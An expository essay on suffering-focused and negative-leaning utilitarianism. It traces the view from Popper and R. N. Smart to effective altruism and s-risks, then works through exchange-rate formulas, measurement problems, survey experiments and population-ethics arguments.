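# Suffering-focused and negative-leaning utilitarianism, and risks of astronomical suffering

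## Utilitarianism, effective altruism and the far future

Negative-leaning utilitarianism is the moral view that happiness is good and suffering is bad, but suffering counts for more. Someone who holds it will sometimes reject a large gain in happiness because it comes with too much suffering, even when the happiness is greater than the suffering. It belongs to a wider family of views, suffering-focused ethics, which all give special priority to reducing suffering. In their general introduction to the family, Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding say that views can be suffering-focused to different degrees and that many are not utilitarian. Some add rights and duties, some centre on the virtue of compassion, and some limit the priority to politics. At the extreme, negative utilitarianism holds that only reducing suffering matters, or that reducing suffering comes before any gain in happiness.

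Over the last fifteen years or so, people with these views have begun to consider the far future. If humans or their machines settle other solar systems, the number of beings able to suffer could grow far beyond anything Earth has held. Some regard this danger, which they call a suffering risk or s-risk, as the most important there is. Their reasoning draws on a few concepts from moral philosophy and the effective altruism movement.

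### The basic concepts

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome. Suppose a woman can drive an injured stranger to hospital only by breaking a promise to meet a friend. A consequentialist says she should break it if doing so leads to a better outcome, and gives the promise no weight of its own. Consequentialism doesn't specify which outcomes are better. That requires a theory of value, and the dispute over suffering is almost entirely about which theory of value to accept.

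Hedonic utilitarians, as J. J. C. Smart (1956) defined them, hold that the goodness of an act's consequences depends only on how pleasurable they are. John Stuart Mill insisted that the standard is the happiness "of all concerned", giving the agent's own happiness no extra weight, and he extended it to "the whole sentient creation", so a cow's pain counts along with the farmer's. Classical utilitarianism puts happiness and suffering on one scale and lets equal amounts cancel. Suppose a loud festival gives a town ten units of enjoyment and causes its neighbours four units of misery, while a quiet one gives five units of enjoyment and hurts nobody. A classical utilitarian picks the loud festival, by six to five. A negative-leaning utilitarian who counts suffering double picks the quiet one, by five to two.

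The outcomes in that example contain the same people. Many choices lead to outcomes with different people, and to compare those a utilitarian needs a view about populations. On the total view, one adds up the welfare of everybody who ever lives, so a new happy life improves the world just as extra happiness for an existing person would. A thousand people with five units of welfare each (5,000 in total) make a better world than six hundred with eight each (4,800). Likewise, a new miserable life makes the world worse. How new lives are counted matters a great deal for the far future, because almost everyone who could live then does not exist yet and might never exist.

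Because the far future is uncertain, people usually compare its possible outcomes by expected value, multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of harm to a million people comes to 10,000 expected victims, and so outranks certain harm to 5,000. In an introduction to s-risks, Tobias Baumann (2017) uses this method to conclude that they plausibly outweigh present-day suffering, because their scale would be so much greater. The conclusion depends on the probability not being negligible. Baumann acknowledges that most people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny chance by enormous stakes, but replies that the chance is not tiny, since vast suffering could come about in many unrelated ways. The strength of that reply depends on how likely those scenarios are, which has to be estimated before expected value can be calculated.

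Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and working hours. A donor who wants to help blind people, for instance, would ask how many sight-saving operations she could fund for the price of training one guide dog. Part of the movement has adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. Baumann gives the two usual premises, that when a person lives has no moral significance in itself and that the future will probably hold many more individuals than the present. By the first premise, sealing a poison dump so that it cannot leak in three thousand years does as much good, per person spared, as stopping a leak today. Baumann adds in a footnote that he does not think the far future is many orders of magnitude more important, a more modest position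 than some longtermists take.

Longtermists have paid most attention to existential risks, which would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A pandemic that killed every human being is a clear example. On the total view, most of the loss in such a catastrophe lies in the happy lives that would have followed, whose number the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate. An s-risk is the risk of a future that contains suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann uses factory farming as his model. It arose because technology made meat cheap and people were indifferent enough to let it happen, though hardly anyone set out to torment animals. He writes that whether one finds existential risks or s-risks more urgent depends on "tricky moral judgments regarding population ethics".

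### Popper's endnotes and Smart's reply

The idea that suffering comes first is much older than the modern debate about it. Knutsson and Vinding point to Shantideva, an eighth-century Mahayana Buddhist philosopher who argued that we should "dispel the pains of all". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* adds Epicurus and, among moderns, Arthur Schopenhauer and the Victorian writer Edmund Gurney. These thinkers anticipated the priority on suffering, but mostly not the utilitarianism. The modern debate began in the endnotes of a book about Plato and totalitarianism.

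In a note to chapter 5 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper lists what he considers the most important principles of humanitarian ethics: tolerance towards everyone who is not himself intolerant, the idea that all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering, and the fight against tyranny. Based on the second, he proposes replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". He says the new formula could become "one of the fundamental principles (admittedly not the only one) of public policy".

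Popper returns to the point in a note to the ninth chapter, where he writes that there is, "from the ethical point of view, no symmetry between suffering and happiness". A person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is already doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. He adds that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when the pleasure is one person's and the pain another's. He argues that we should demand the least avoidable suffering for all, and that unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, should be shared as equally as possible.

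Philosophers still disagree about whether this was a moral theory or a maxim for governments. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord (2013) reads it as a maxim, one of three rules of thumb that, he says, Popper never meant as a criterion of right action. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls this a misreading. It argues that the passage about symmetry comes from a different note than the three principles, that Popper does not invoke the principles in or around that passage, and that nothing there limits the claim to politics.

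Popper's text does not fully support either side. The two notes are more closely connected than the Center claims. In the passage on symmetry, Popper refers the reader back to the second of his three principles, and the notes before and after that passage are about social engineering, his term for the planned reform of institutions. But the Center is right that Popper states the asymmetry as a general moral truth, not one limited to ministers and civil servants, and that he calls his three principles principles of ethics. The most natural reading is that he believed suffering is morally more urgent than happiness in general, and based a maxim for public policy on that belief. He does not claim in either note that an act is right if and only if it leads to the least suffering, as a negative utilitarian would. His demand that suffering be shared equally would also be odd in such a theory, since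 someone who only wants to minimise total suffering has no reason to care who bears it.

Popper's reasons were political as well as moral. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Karl Popper*, he thought that rulers who try to make people happy end up imposing their own scale of values, whereas everybody can recognise poverty, war and disease and agree to fight them. He also objected to treating one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of a later one. This objection is clearly relevant to plans for the far future, though Popper was thinking of revolutionaries.

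The name came from a critic. The Encyclopedia credits Popper with the phrase "negative utilitarianism", but it appears in neither of the two notes, and Ord credits R. N. Smart. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a paper of a few paragraphs, took "Minimize suffering" as a complete standard of conduct and objected that it would oblige a ruler to destroy the human race painlessly if he could. (The objection was not quite new. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised it in 1955 against his own theory.)

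Smart recognised that this argument might not work against Popper, who had two other principles that might forbid the ruler to act. He replied that tolerance and resistance to tyranny can themselves be justified by their effects, since tyranny leads to misery in the long run. He concluded that they are not basic in the way that minimising suffering is, and that anyone who took minimising suffering seriously would let it override them. This is a fair argument against someone who derives the rest of ethics from the reduction of suffering. It does not show that Popper did so, and the theory that entered the textbooks was largely Smart's own construction from Popper's ideas. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should stop us from reading Popper as basing all of ethics on reducing suffering.

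For some decades, philosophers discussed negative utilitarianism mainly to criticize it. J. J. C. Smart (1973) gave it a short section in *Utilitarianism for and against*. The British philosophers H. B. Acton and John Watkins held a symposium on it, and both rejected the version in R. N. Smart's paper. Ord wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher living or dead had ever supported the view. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers with a list of names that includes Watkins. The list refutes Ord's claim, but many of the entries are hedged. Watkins called himself "sort of" a negative utilitarian, and Joseph Mendola proposed a principle that "resembles" the view. The list is good evidence that academic philosophers have often weighted suffering more heavily than happiness, but weaker evidence of support for the strict doctrine.

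### How the view entered effective altruism

Most of the people who extended the idea towards the far future worked outside universities and published online. An early one was David Pearce, a British philosopher whose internet manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) called for the use of biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. His proposal shares Popper's premise but is far from Popper's piecemeal reform. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, an unsigned essay on a website that Pearce maintains, argues that only a global bioengineering project could rid the living world of suffering, an irony that "Sir Karl would not have appreciated". Pearce also coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to relieve the suffering of wild creatures on other planets.

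In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), the American essayist Brian Tomasik argued that settling space would be more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it, even if humans stayed in control. Nobody has yet found extraterrestrial life whose suffering humans could relieve, whereas a civilisation with the energy of many stars could create vast numbers of new beings that suffer. Tomasik thought that people who share his values would probably fail to stop space settlement, and would do better to let others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. He wrote the first version in December 2011, made major revisions in 2012 and 2013, and last updated it in July 2019. The essay is on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that began as the Foundational Research Institute.

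By 2013 negative utilitarianism had enough of a following for Ord, a prominent effective altruist, to write an essay against it. He opens with his surprise that some of his friends and acquaintances in the movement identified as negative utilitarians. This account is limited to his own circle, so it does not show what share of effective altruists held the view.

Ord distinguishes people who give suffering more weight in principle from classical utilitarians, who weigh suffering and happiness equally but may still focus on suffering in practice, either because they think it outweighs happiness in most human lives or because they find it cheaper to relieve pain than to create joy. A survey that asked only about priorities would count these groups together. That would not matter for some decisions, since both groups might fund the same charity. It could matter a great deal for the far future,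 because a classical utilitarian will accept some extra suffering for a large enough gain in happiness, while a strict negative utilitarian will accept none.

The term "s-risk" was in use in the movement by 2017. That year, Max Daniel gave a talk at the Boston meeting of EA Global, the movement's conference series, with a title describing s-risks as "the worst existential risks", and Baumann first published his introduction. The Center for Reducing Suffering now publishes Baumann's text alongside its reply to Ord. Baumann works on s-risks because he thinks reducing severe suffering is morally the most urgent task. He says his concern does not depend on a pessimistic forecast, and he accepts that a future free of suffering is quite possible.

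## How much more suffering can count: the versions of the view

People who call reducing suffering the most urgent task can mean quite different things. One may give a unit of suffering twice the weight of a unit of happiness, another a thousand times the weight, and some refuse to trade the two at all. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord sorts these positions by how much more weight they give suffering than happiness, and simple formulas make the differences exact.

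### The formulas and an example

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome, S the total suffering (both as positive numbers), and V the outcome's value. A classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by V = H − S. A negative-leaning utilitarian uses V = H − kS, where k, the exchange rate, is greater than 1. If k is 3, one unit of suffering is worth accepting only for more than three units of happiness. Ord calls this view weak negative utilitarianism.

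A strong negative utilitarian leaves happiness out and uses V = −S. On this view, happiness matters only when it reduces suffering, for instance by keeping a nurse from quitting.

Lexical negative utilitarians compare outcomes by suffering first, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. The outcome with less suffering is better however much happiness the other contains, and happiness matters only to break ties. People who hold a threshold view give this priority only to suffering beyond some level of intensity. They first minimise that extreme suffering, and then weigh happiness against ordinary suffering in the usual way.

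Suppose the government of a small island has to choose between policies that would all affect the same hundred inhabitants. Deep pearl diving would make them rich, but some divers would surface too fast and end up in agony. Shallow diving would pay less and injure fewer people. Fishing would provide a modest living with some boredom and seasickness. The government could also put a sedative in the water supply that would leave everyone feeling almost nothing, with or without music in the evenings.

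| Policy | Happiness (H) | Suffering (S) | Extreme part of S | H − S | H − 3S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep diving | 100 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Shallow diving | 80 | 15 | 3 | 65 | 35 |
| Fishing | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Sedative with music | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Sedative without music | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The classical utilitarian picks deep diving, and the negative-leaning utilitarian with k = 3 picks shallow diving. Someone with a threshold view rules out both kinds of diving because of the agony and picks fishing as the best remaining option. The lexical negative utilitarian picks the sedative with music. The strong negative utilitarian also picks the sedative but is indifferent to the music.

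The negative-leaning utilitarian's choice depends on the exchange rate k. Below k = 4/3 she agrees with the classical utilitarian. Between 4/3 and 4 she prefers shallow diving, between 4 and about 5.6 she prefers fishing, and above that she prefers the sedative with music. So on a fixed list of options, a high enough k leads to the same choice as the lexical view. The two views can still lead to different choices if the amount of happiness on offer can grow. Even at k = 1,000 she would give up the sedative for fishing if fishing brought more than 9,010 units of happiness, while the lexical negative utilitarian wouldn't do so for any amount. This difference could be decisive in a future with trillions of people.

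Ord also allows the exchange rate to vary. Suppose someone counts ordinary suffering once and extreme suffering ten times. She scores deep diving at −20, shallow diving at 38 and fishing at 50, so she picks fishing, like the person with the threshold view. But she would switch to shallow diving if it brought more than 12 extra units of happiness. A rate that rises with intensity is probably closest to what many people mean when they say that torture is in a different class from a headache, though they may not have considered whether the rate ever becomes infinite.

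It also matters what the threshold applies to. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, applies it to whole lives. On his definition there is some level of lifetime welfare, that of a tortured life, such that for any population X and any group Y of people with good lives,

X ≻ X + Y + [one tortured life],

where "≻" means "is morally better than". In words, adding a single tortured life makes things worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. This is narrower than a threshold for moments of pain. A woman who spends one hour in agony and eighty years in contentment may be far above Mogensen's line, though her hour is beyond any threshold for intensity. Mogensen also points out that his definition only ranks populations, and so does not by itself imply anything about what anyone ought to do. He doesn't claim that we should accept it.

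Another route to V = −S is to hold that nothing has positive value for its own sake, which Knutsson and Vinding find plausible. On their view, a life can be flawed or flawless, but no better than flawless. They accept that people feel excitement and amusement, but don't think such states are a positive counterpart to suffering. Someone who agrees has nothing to count under H. She might still object to the sedative, because the islanders may want to stay awake, and Knutsson and Vinding count frustrated preferences as flaws too. They say that their priority on suffering doesn't depend on the claim that nothing has positive value for its own sake.

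### Views that look similar

Some classical utilitarians make nearly the same choices as negative-leaning ones, because they think the worst pains are much more intense than the best pleasures. Suppose Vera and Tom both say that it would take ten minutes of the greatest joy to make up for one minute of being burned. Vera is a classical utilitarian who thinks burning is ten times as intense as the joy. Tom thinks they are equally intense but gives suffering ten times the weight, so his k is 10. If they learned that burning is twice as intense as the joy, Vera would say that two minutes of joy is enough, and Tom would say that it takes twenty. They also disagree about small pains and pleasures. If both think a stubbed toe is about as intense as the pleasure of a good biscuit, Vera would say that one biscuit makes up for the toe, and Tom would say that it takes ten.

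Ord thinks that people drawn to negative utilitarianism would do better to remain classical utilitarians and prioritize reducing suffering for practical reasons. A classical utilitarian who follows this advice would switch back to promoting happiness if that came to do more good with the same resources.

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, whether the benefit is relief or joy. This is easily confused with giving more weight to suffering, since people who suffer tend to be badly off. Popper's contrast between someone in pain and "a man who is doing well anyway" mixes the two ideas. Ord separates them by asking whether you would rather spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Suppose the fortunate person has a headache that amounts to 5 units of suffering, and the wretched person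 would get 5 units of happiness from an afternoon by the sea. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness (k = 3), curing the headache is worth 15 and the afternoon is worth 5. A prioritarian would probably still choose the afternoon.

Ord says that anyone who prefers the afternoon, or even hesitates, was at least partly motivated by concern for the worst off. That seems right, but this concern need not be the only motive. Someone who thinks that suffering counts double might still choose the afternoon because the other person's life is so bad.

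Antinatalists think it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring new people into existence. A negative-leaning utilitarian has no general objection to it. With k = 3, she welcomes a child who will have 90 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, since 90 − 60 leaves 30. If the suffering were 40, the total would be −30 and she would regret the birth. She becomes an antinatalist only if she also believes that nearly all lives have a negative total. An antinatalist may also weigh happiness and suffering equally for people who already exist. Similarly, Ord classes the view of David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, as one about population ethics and not as negative utilitarianism.

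The same goes for the asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable person is bad while creating a happy one is neither good nor bad. Someone can accept the asymmetry with k = 1, because it concerns who gets counted rather than how much their suffering counts, which is what k measures.

### What is a unit of suffering?

So far we have assumed that one unit of suffering is as large as one unit of happiness. Suppose the islanders start measuring suffering in units a third of the old size. The suffering from deep diving is now 90 units instead of 30. A classical utilitarian using the new units gets 100 − 90 = 10, the same score that the negative-leaning utilitarian with k = 3 got using the old ones. The scores of the other policies match too, and the two utilitarians rank every possible outcome the same way. Saying that k is 3 is therefore meaningless until something else fixes the size of the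 units.

Ord thinks that this makes negative-leaning utilitarianism look incoherent. He can think of only two ways to measure happiness and suffering on one scale. The first is by how morally good or bad they are. But then a unit of suffering is by definition exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good, so k is 1 and the view is just classical utilitarianism. The second is by how much they add to or take away from a person's wellbeing. This gives k a meaning, but Ord finds the result unacceptable, because a negative-leaning utilitarian must then condemn some trades that make the person who accepts them better off. He regards this as his main argument against all forms of the view.

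The first half of this dilemma is a bigger problem for classical utilitarians than Ord suggests. If they measure amounts by moral value, "equal amounts count equally" is true by definition and can't be evidence against any other view. Vera and Tom would then disagree only about how many units of suffering a minute of burning contains. To make their view a substantive claim, classical utilitarians need a unit that is independent of moral value as much as their opponents do.

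In an essay on measuring happiness and suffering, Knutsson sets out what such a unit would have to do. To say that a group's happiness exceeds its suffering, we need a single scale for both that has a zero point, applies to everyone and lets us add. If Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, the sum is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the group's happiness slightly exceeds its suffering. We could double all the numbers without changing anything, but the ratios between them have to be real. Length and weight can be measured this way. According to Knutsson, most economists reject the idea that utility can be too, although by utility they usually mean what people prefer or choose, not how they feel. Philosophers are somewhat more hopeful.

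The most developed proposal takes as its unit the smallest difference in pleasure or displeasure that a person can perceive. It goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö defends a version of it. Tännsjö also counts differences that people notice only indirectly. If B feels the same as A, and C feels the same as B, but C feels worse than A, then there must be a real difference between A and B or between B and C. Using this unit would avoid Ord's dilemma about k. A negative-leaning utilitarian with k = 3 could say that one perceptible step down from neutral matters as much as three steps up.

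Knutsson has several objections to this measure. A fish can't report its smallest noticeable differences. A person who reports that one pain is slightly worse than another may be making a value judgment, in which case the measure isn't independent of values. Most importantly, if Adam can distinguish twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, it doesn't follow that he suffers twice as much. He may just be better at telling experiences apart. Tännsjö sees nothing wrong with counting people with finer sensibilities for more, since he thinks that someone who feels more has more at stake. But the problem is worse with minds unlike ours. An engineer could in theory design a mind that notices extremely small steps, and Knutsson is reluctant to say that it would feel vastly more.

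A video by Benthamite answers Ord with a unit from physics. It defines one unit of happiness as the state of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering as the state of the brain that suffers most, built from the same number. Although nobody can build either brain, this shows that one can define a common unit without first deciding how to trade happiness against suffering, so the charge of incoherence fails if it means that no such definition is possible. It is much less clear why equal numbers of particles should mean equal amounts of feeling. If pain were easier to build than joy, the most miserable brain's feeling might be far more intense than the happiest one's, and anyone who cares about intensity would want to correct for that.

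Better instruments wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a device for measuring pleasure, and a modern version might scan the brain. Knutsson replies that whoever calibrated it would already need to know which brain process counts as twice as much suffering as another counts as happiness.

Questionnaires are more practical. *The comparability of subjective scales*, a paper on the Happier Lives Institute's website, tentatively defends the claim that people's reports of their happiness and life satisfaction are comparable, so that a one-point step means the same for different people. If the claim holds, and if we also know which point is neutral, we can give k a clear meaning by counting each point below neutral k times as much as each point above it. This is the most promising option for ordinary human lives, but it doesn't help with animals or with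 people in too much agony to fill in a questionnaire.

Knutsson concludes that no such quantities exist. When people say that some suffering is greater than some happiness, he thinks they are partly expressing how bad they find the one and how good they find the other. If he is right, nothing beyond their own evaluations could settle the disagreement between Vera and Tom, because the instrument that would have distinguished their views can't exist. Knutsson cites Tomasik as someone who is open about this. Tomasik learns the facts, picks numbers that reflect how much he cares, and does the arithmetic. "It's my party, and I'll use the numbers I want to", he says. Knutsson sees some merit in this, because the result can surprise the person doing the sums and make him revise either the numbers or his overall judgement. He asks everyone else to explain what they are adding up.

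I think the sensible response is to tie k to examples. — 

a day with a kidney stone, say, against days as good as one's wedding. Someone who wants ten such days for one with the stone has stated a price that others can understand and dispute. The price combines two judgements, how much more intense the pain is and how much extra weight it deserves, and 5 × 2 gives the same price as 10 × 1. For most decisions the price is all that matters.

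Strong and lexical negative utilitarians avoid much of this trouble, which makes their views easier to state than the moderate one. They still have to compare one person's suffering with another's, but they don't need a shared unit for suffering and happiness because they never weigh an amount of one against an amount of the other.

### Where people draw the line

Psychologists have asked people how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, recruited online in the United States. In the first, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some with constant feelings like falling in love and the rest with constant feelings like being tortured. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than that it doesn't. The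 average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who considered the share of happy time within each life gave almost the same answer, 75%.

This looks like a k of 3, but the researchers recognized that torture may be more intense than falling in love. In that case, a classical utilitarian could give the same answer.

In a second experiment, 356 people saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with −1 and +1 as very mild states. The average required share was 72% when both groups felt extreme emotions and 65% when both felt mild ones. This fits an exchange rate that rises with intensity, but the difference was not significant under the stricter of two statistical tests.

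No single k fits participants' answers in the mixed cases. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the others suffered extremely, participants wanted 82% to be happy. If we take the scale literally, a classical utilitarian would want more than 99%. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, participants wanted 62%, while a classical utilitarian would accept about 1%. Participants seem to have mostly considered how many people were in each group, and adjusted only a little for how strongly each group felt.

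The third experiment is the most relevant to k. Caviola and colleagues told 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants would consider an hour of each neutral overall. They excluded the four people who didn't accept this. On average, participants still wanted 62% of the population to be happy, or 60% of each life, which implies a k of about 1.5 or 1.6. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would. The average combines a large group who weigh the two equally with a larger group who want more happiness, some of them much more.

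Two further experiments went against the researchers' expectations. They asked how much better or worse a world would become if one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person joined it. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, 157 participants rated the happy addition 5.06 and the unhappy one 3.08, so the improvement and the harm were about the same size. The result held with 369 new participants, for both an empty world and one with ten billion people. These participants accepted neither a k above 1 nor the asymmetry about creating people. The researchers suggest that people may think differently when they judge a change to a population than when they judge a whole population.

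People give more extreme answers when asked whether they would act. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it for ten beneficiaries, and of those asked how many it would take, all but one said no number was enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that people asked about pushing a button to create a new world wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Reluctance to cause harm oneself could explain much of this, and a few very high answers can pull up an average.

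David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, calls the paper a strong start but wants follow-up work before anyone is reasonably confident about what people in general think. That seems fair, but the experiments do show that many people without a philosophical theory give suffering somewhat more weight, and that how much more depends heavily on the question.

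In another experiment, 789 participants compared civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. When everyone was happy, they preferred the larger civilisation if the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, but the smaller one if it was between one billion and ten billion. Some mentioned overcrowding, although the researchers had told them to assume there was none. Participants also became less favourable towards large populations when lives were neutral. Even after the researchers adjusted for this, participants cared more about keeping unhappy populations small than about making happy ones large.

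## Reasons for giving suffering more weight

Many people give suffering extra weight, but they might be wrong to. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino, is the best-known attempt to justify doing so. It gives four arguments. A reader can accept any of them without the others, and they support quite different views about how much more suffering should count.

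### Making people happy or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." To illustrate this, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a traveller who has time to visit only one of two planets. On one, she could give 1,000 miserable beings the means to live happily. The other is empty, and she could bring a million happy beings into existence there. Many people would help the miserable thousand. Yet hardly anyone would keep 1,000 existing beings happy if that meant creating a million miserable ones. So we seem to discount the happiness of beings who might exist, but not their misery.

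One argument for giving suffering more weight concerns decisions about who will exist. If we create a miserable being, things go badly for someone, but if we don't create a happy one, nobody exists to miss out. On this view, we have a strong reason to prevent miserable lives and little or no reason to create happy ones. David Benatar similarly claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Christoph Fehige applies the idea to preferences, arguing that we should satisfy the ones people have but gain nothing by creating new ones and then satisfying them. Peter Singer once compared this to debt, since it is good to pay off a debt but there is little point in taking one on just to pay it off.

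Narveson's slogan is about existing people rather than suffering, since it also supports making contented people happier. Arithmetic on the two planets shows that the slogan has little to do with the exchange rate k. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 and a miserable one consists of 10 units of suffering. Each rescue is then worth 10k + 10, and each new happy life is worth 10. Someone who counts all lives, existing or not, would prefer the thousand rescues to the million new lives only if k were above 999. Few people who choose the rescue would set k that high, so they more likely discount the million new lives because those beings don't exist yet.

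Neutrality about new lives is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple could have a fairly happy child, a very happy child or no child. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having the fairly happy child is as good as having the very happy one, which is absurd. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this problem in its notes and cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who warns that neutrality can lead to paradoxes that are hard to avoid.

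One could say instead that a new life makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good, because the outcomes aren't fully comparable. John Broome, who examined neutrality at length in *Weighing Lives* (2004), found a problem with this too. Suppose Ann can choose between:

- A: Ann has 6 units of welfare and no child.
- B: Ann has 6 and her child has 4.
- C: Ann has 5 and her child has 6.

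C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both, and in C the total is higher and they share it more equally. If new lives are neutral, C should be worse than A, since Ann loses a unit and the child's life adds no value to offset the loss. But if A is better than C and C is better than B, then A is better than B. That would mean the child in B makes things worse, so the new life isn't neutral. To keep neutrality, we have to deny that C is worse than A. A supposedly neutral life then cancels out Ann's loss, which is why Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

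Fehige's theory avoids both problems by counting only frustrated preferences. The very happy child has fewer of them than the fairly happy one, so having her is better, and having no child is at least as good as having either. The theory is consistent, but most people who like Narveson's slogan would not accept its implication that a child with a wonderful life and one bad toothache makes the world worse than if she had never existed.

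A more cautious version is that creating happy lives is good but matters less than helping people who are suffering. Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, a response to the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that even if happy new lives have value, it doesn't follow that any number of them could outweigh the extreme suffering of trillions of other beings.

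For new lives, strict neutrality has much the same effect as an infinite k, because no number of happy lives makes up for a miserable one. That could matter more than k itself in the far future, when nearly everyone would be a new person. But the neutrality intuition is less common than one might expect. Caviola and colleagues' participants didn't show it when they judged adding one person to a world.

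### Suffering that nothing makes up for

Suppose you can either die painlessly now or undergo a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality with no memory of the torture. The Center on Long-Term Risk sets up the choice this way so that you compare only the experiences themselves, without other reasons for accepting torture, such as saving your family or finishing your life's work.

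The argument's first premise is that a well-informed person would refuse to undergo some suffering no matter how much happiness followed. The second is that if happiness can't make up for suffering within a single life, it can't do so when the happiness belongs to someone else. So no amount of happiness makes up for this suffering, whoever enjoys it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that some people would accept the torture, but replies that what they accept for themselves doesn't settle what they may impose on others. If you walk barefoot over hot sand to swim in the sea, the swim can be worth the pain. But a computer that creates conscious moments could use a tenth of its capacity for moments of burning feet and the rest for moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious that you should run this program, because whoever has the hot-sand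 moment never gets to swim.

This is a good reason to think that trades between people need more justification than trades within a life, but it applies to mild pain as much as to torture. If it is decisive, we should never create any pain for the sake of someone else's pleasure, and we don't need a special rule about agony. Otherwise, people who would accept the week of torture still count against the argument.

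Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" seems to make the same point without asking anyone to accept torture. Omelas is a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a filthy, locked room. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few leave and never come back. Readers who sympathise with those who leave may conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for what the child suffers.

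Mogensen thinks we sympathize with those who leave Omelas for another reason. The citizens use an innocent child as a means to their own happiness, which is wrong whatever the totals of happiness and suffering, and those who leave want no part in it. Their leaving doesn't help the child, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to improve the outcome. Mogensen then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that Omelas gains nothing from her suffering, although rescuing her would still destroy the city's happiness. In this case, he no longer finds it obvious that she should be rescued.

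Jamie Mayerfeld defends a general duty to relieve suffering in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). Mogensen reports that Mayerfeld considered a case by William James similar to Omelas, and that his intuition against the trade-off remained even when nobody used the sufferer as a means. The Omelas story therefore supports lexical priority only for readers who react like Mayerfeld. Other readers can condemn Omelas and still accept any exchange rate between suffering and happiness.

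### The very repugnant conclusion

Population ethics offers a cleaner test because its cases don't require anyone to wrong anyone else. Derek Parfit noticed that on the total view, for any population of very happy people, there is a better and much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. In the very repugnant conclusion, the better population also includes people in agony. *Biting the (Philosophical) Bullet* (2022) quotes Holden Karnofsky's example, which compares a world of 10<sup>18</sup> flourishing people with a world of 10<sup>18</sup> people who suffer horribly and a still larger number, N, whose lives are mediocre but worth living. A classical utilitarian has to prefer the second world if N is large enough.

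Suppose a flourishing life contains 100 units of happiness, a horrible life 100 units of suffering, and a mediocre life one unit of happiness. A world of 10<sup>18</sup> flourishing lives is then worth 10<sup>20</sup> units. For a classical utilitarian, a world of 10<sup>18</sup> horrible lives and N mediocre ones is better once N passes 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, N must pass 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> at k = 3 and about 10<sup>23</sup> at k = 1,000. The required number grows with k but is finite for any finite k, so a negative-leaning utilitarian with a finite k accepts the very repugnant conclusion too.

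Many people find this impossible to believe, but their reasons may differ. Some object to the agony, and others to giving up flourishing lives for mediocre ones, as in Parfit's original case. You can tell which reason is yours by imagining that the extra people in Karnofsky's second world flourish as well. If you would now prefer that world once it has enough of them, you object to how mediocre lives add up on the total view, and you don't think agony has lexical priority.

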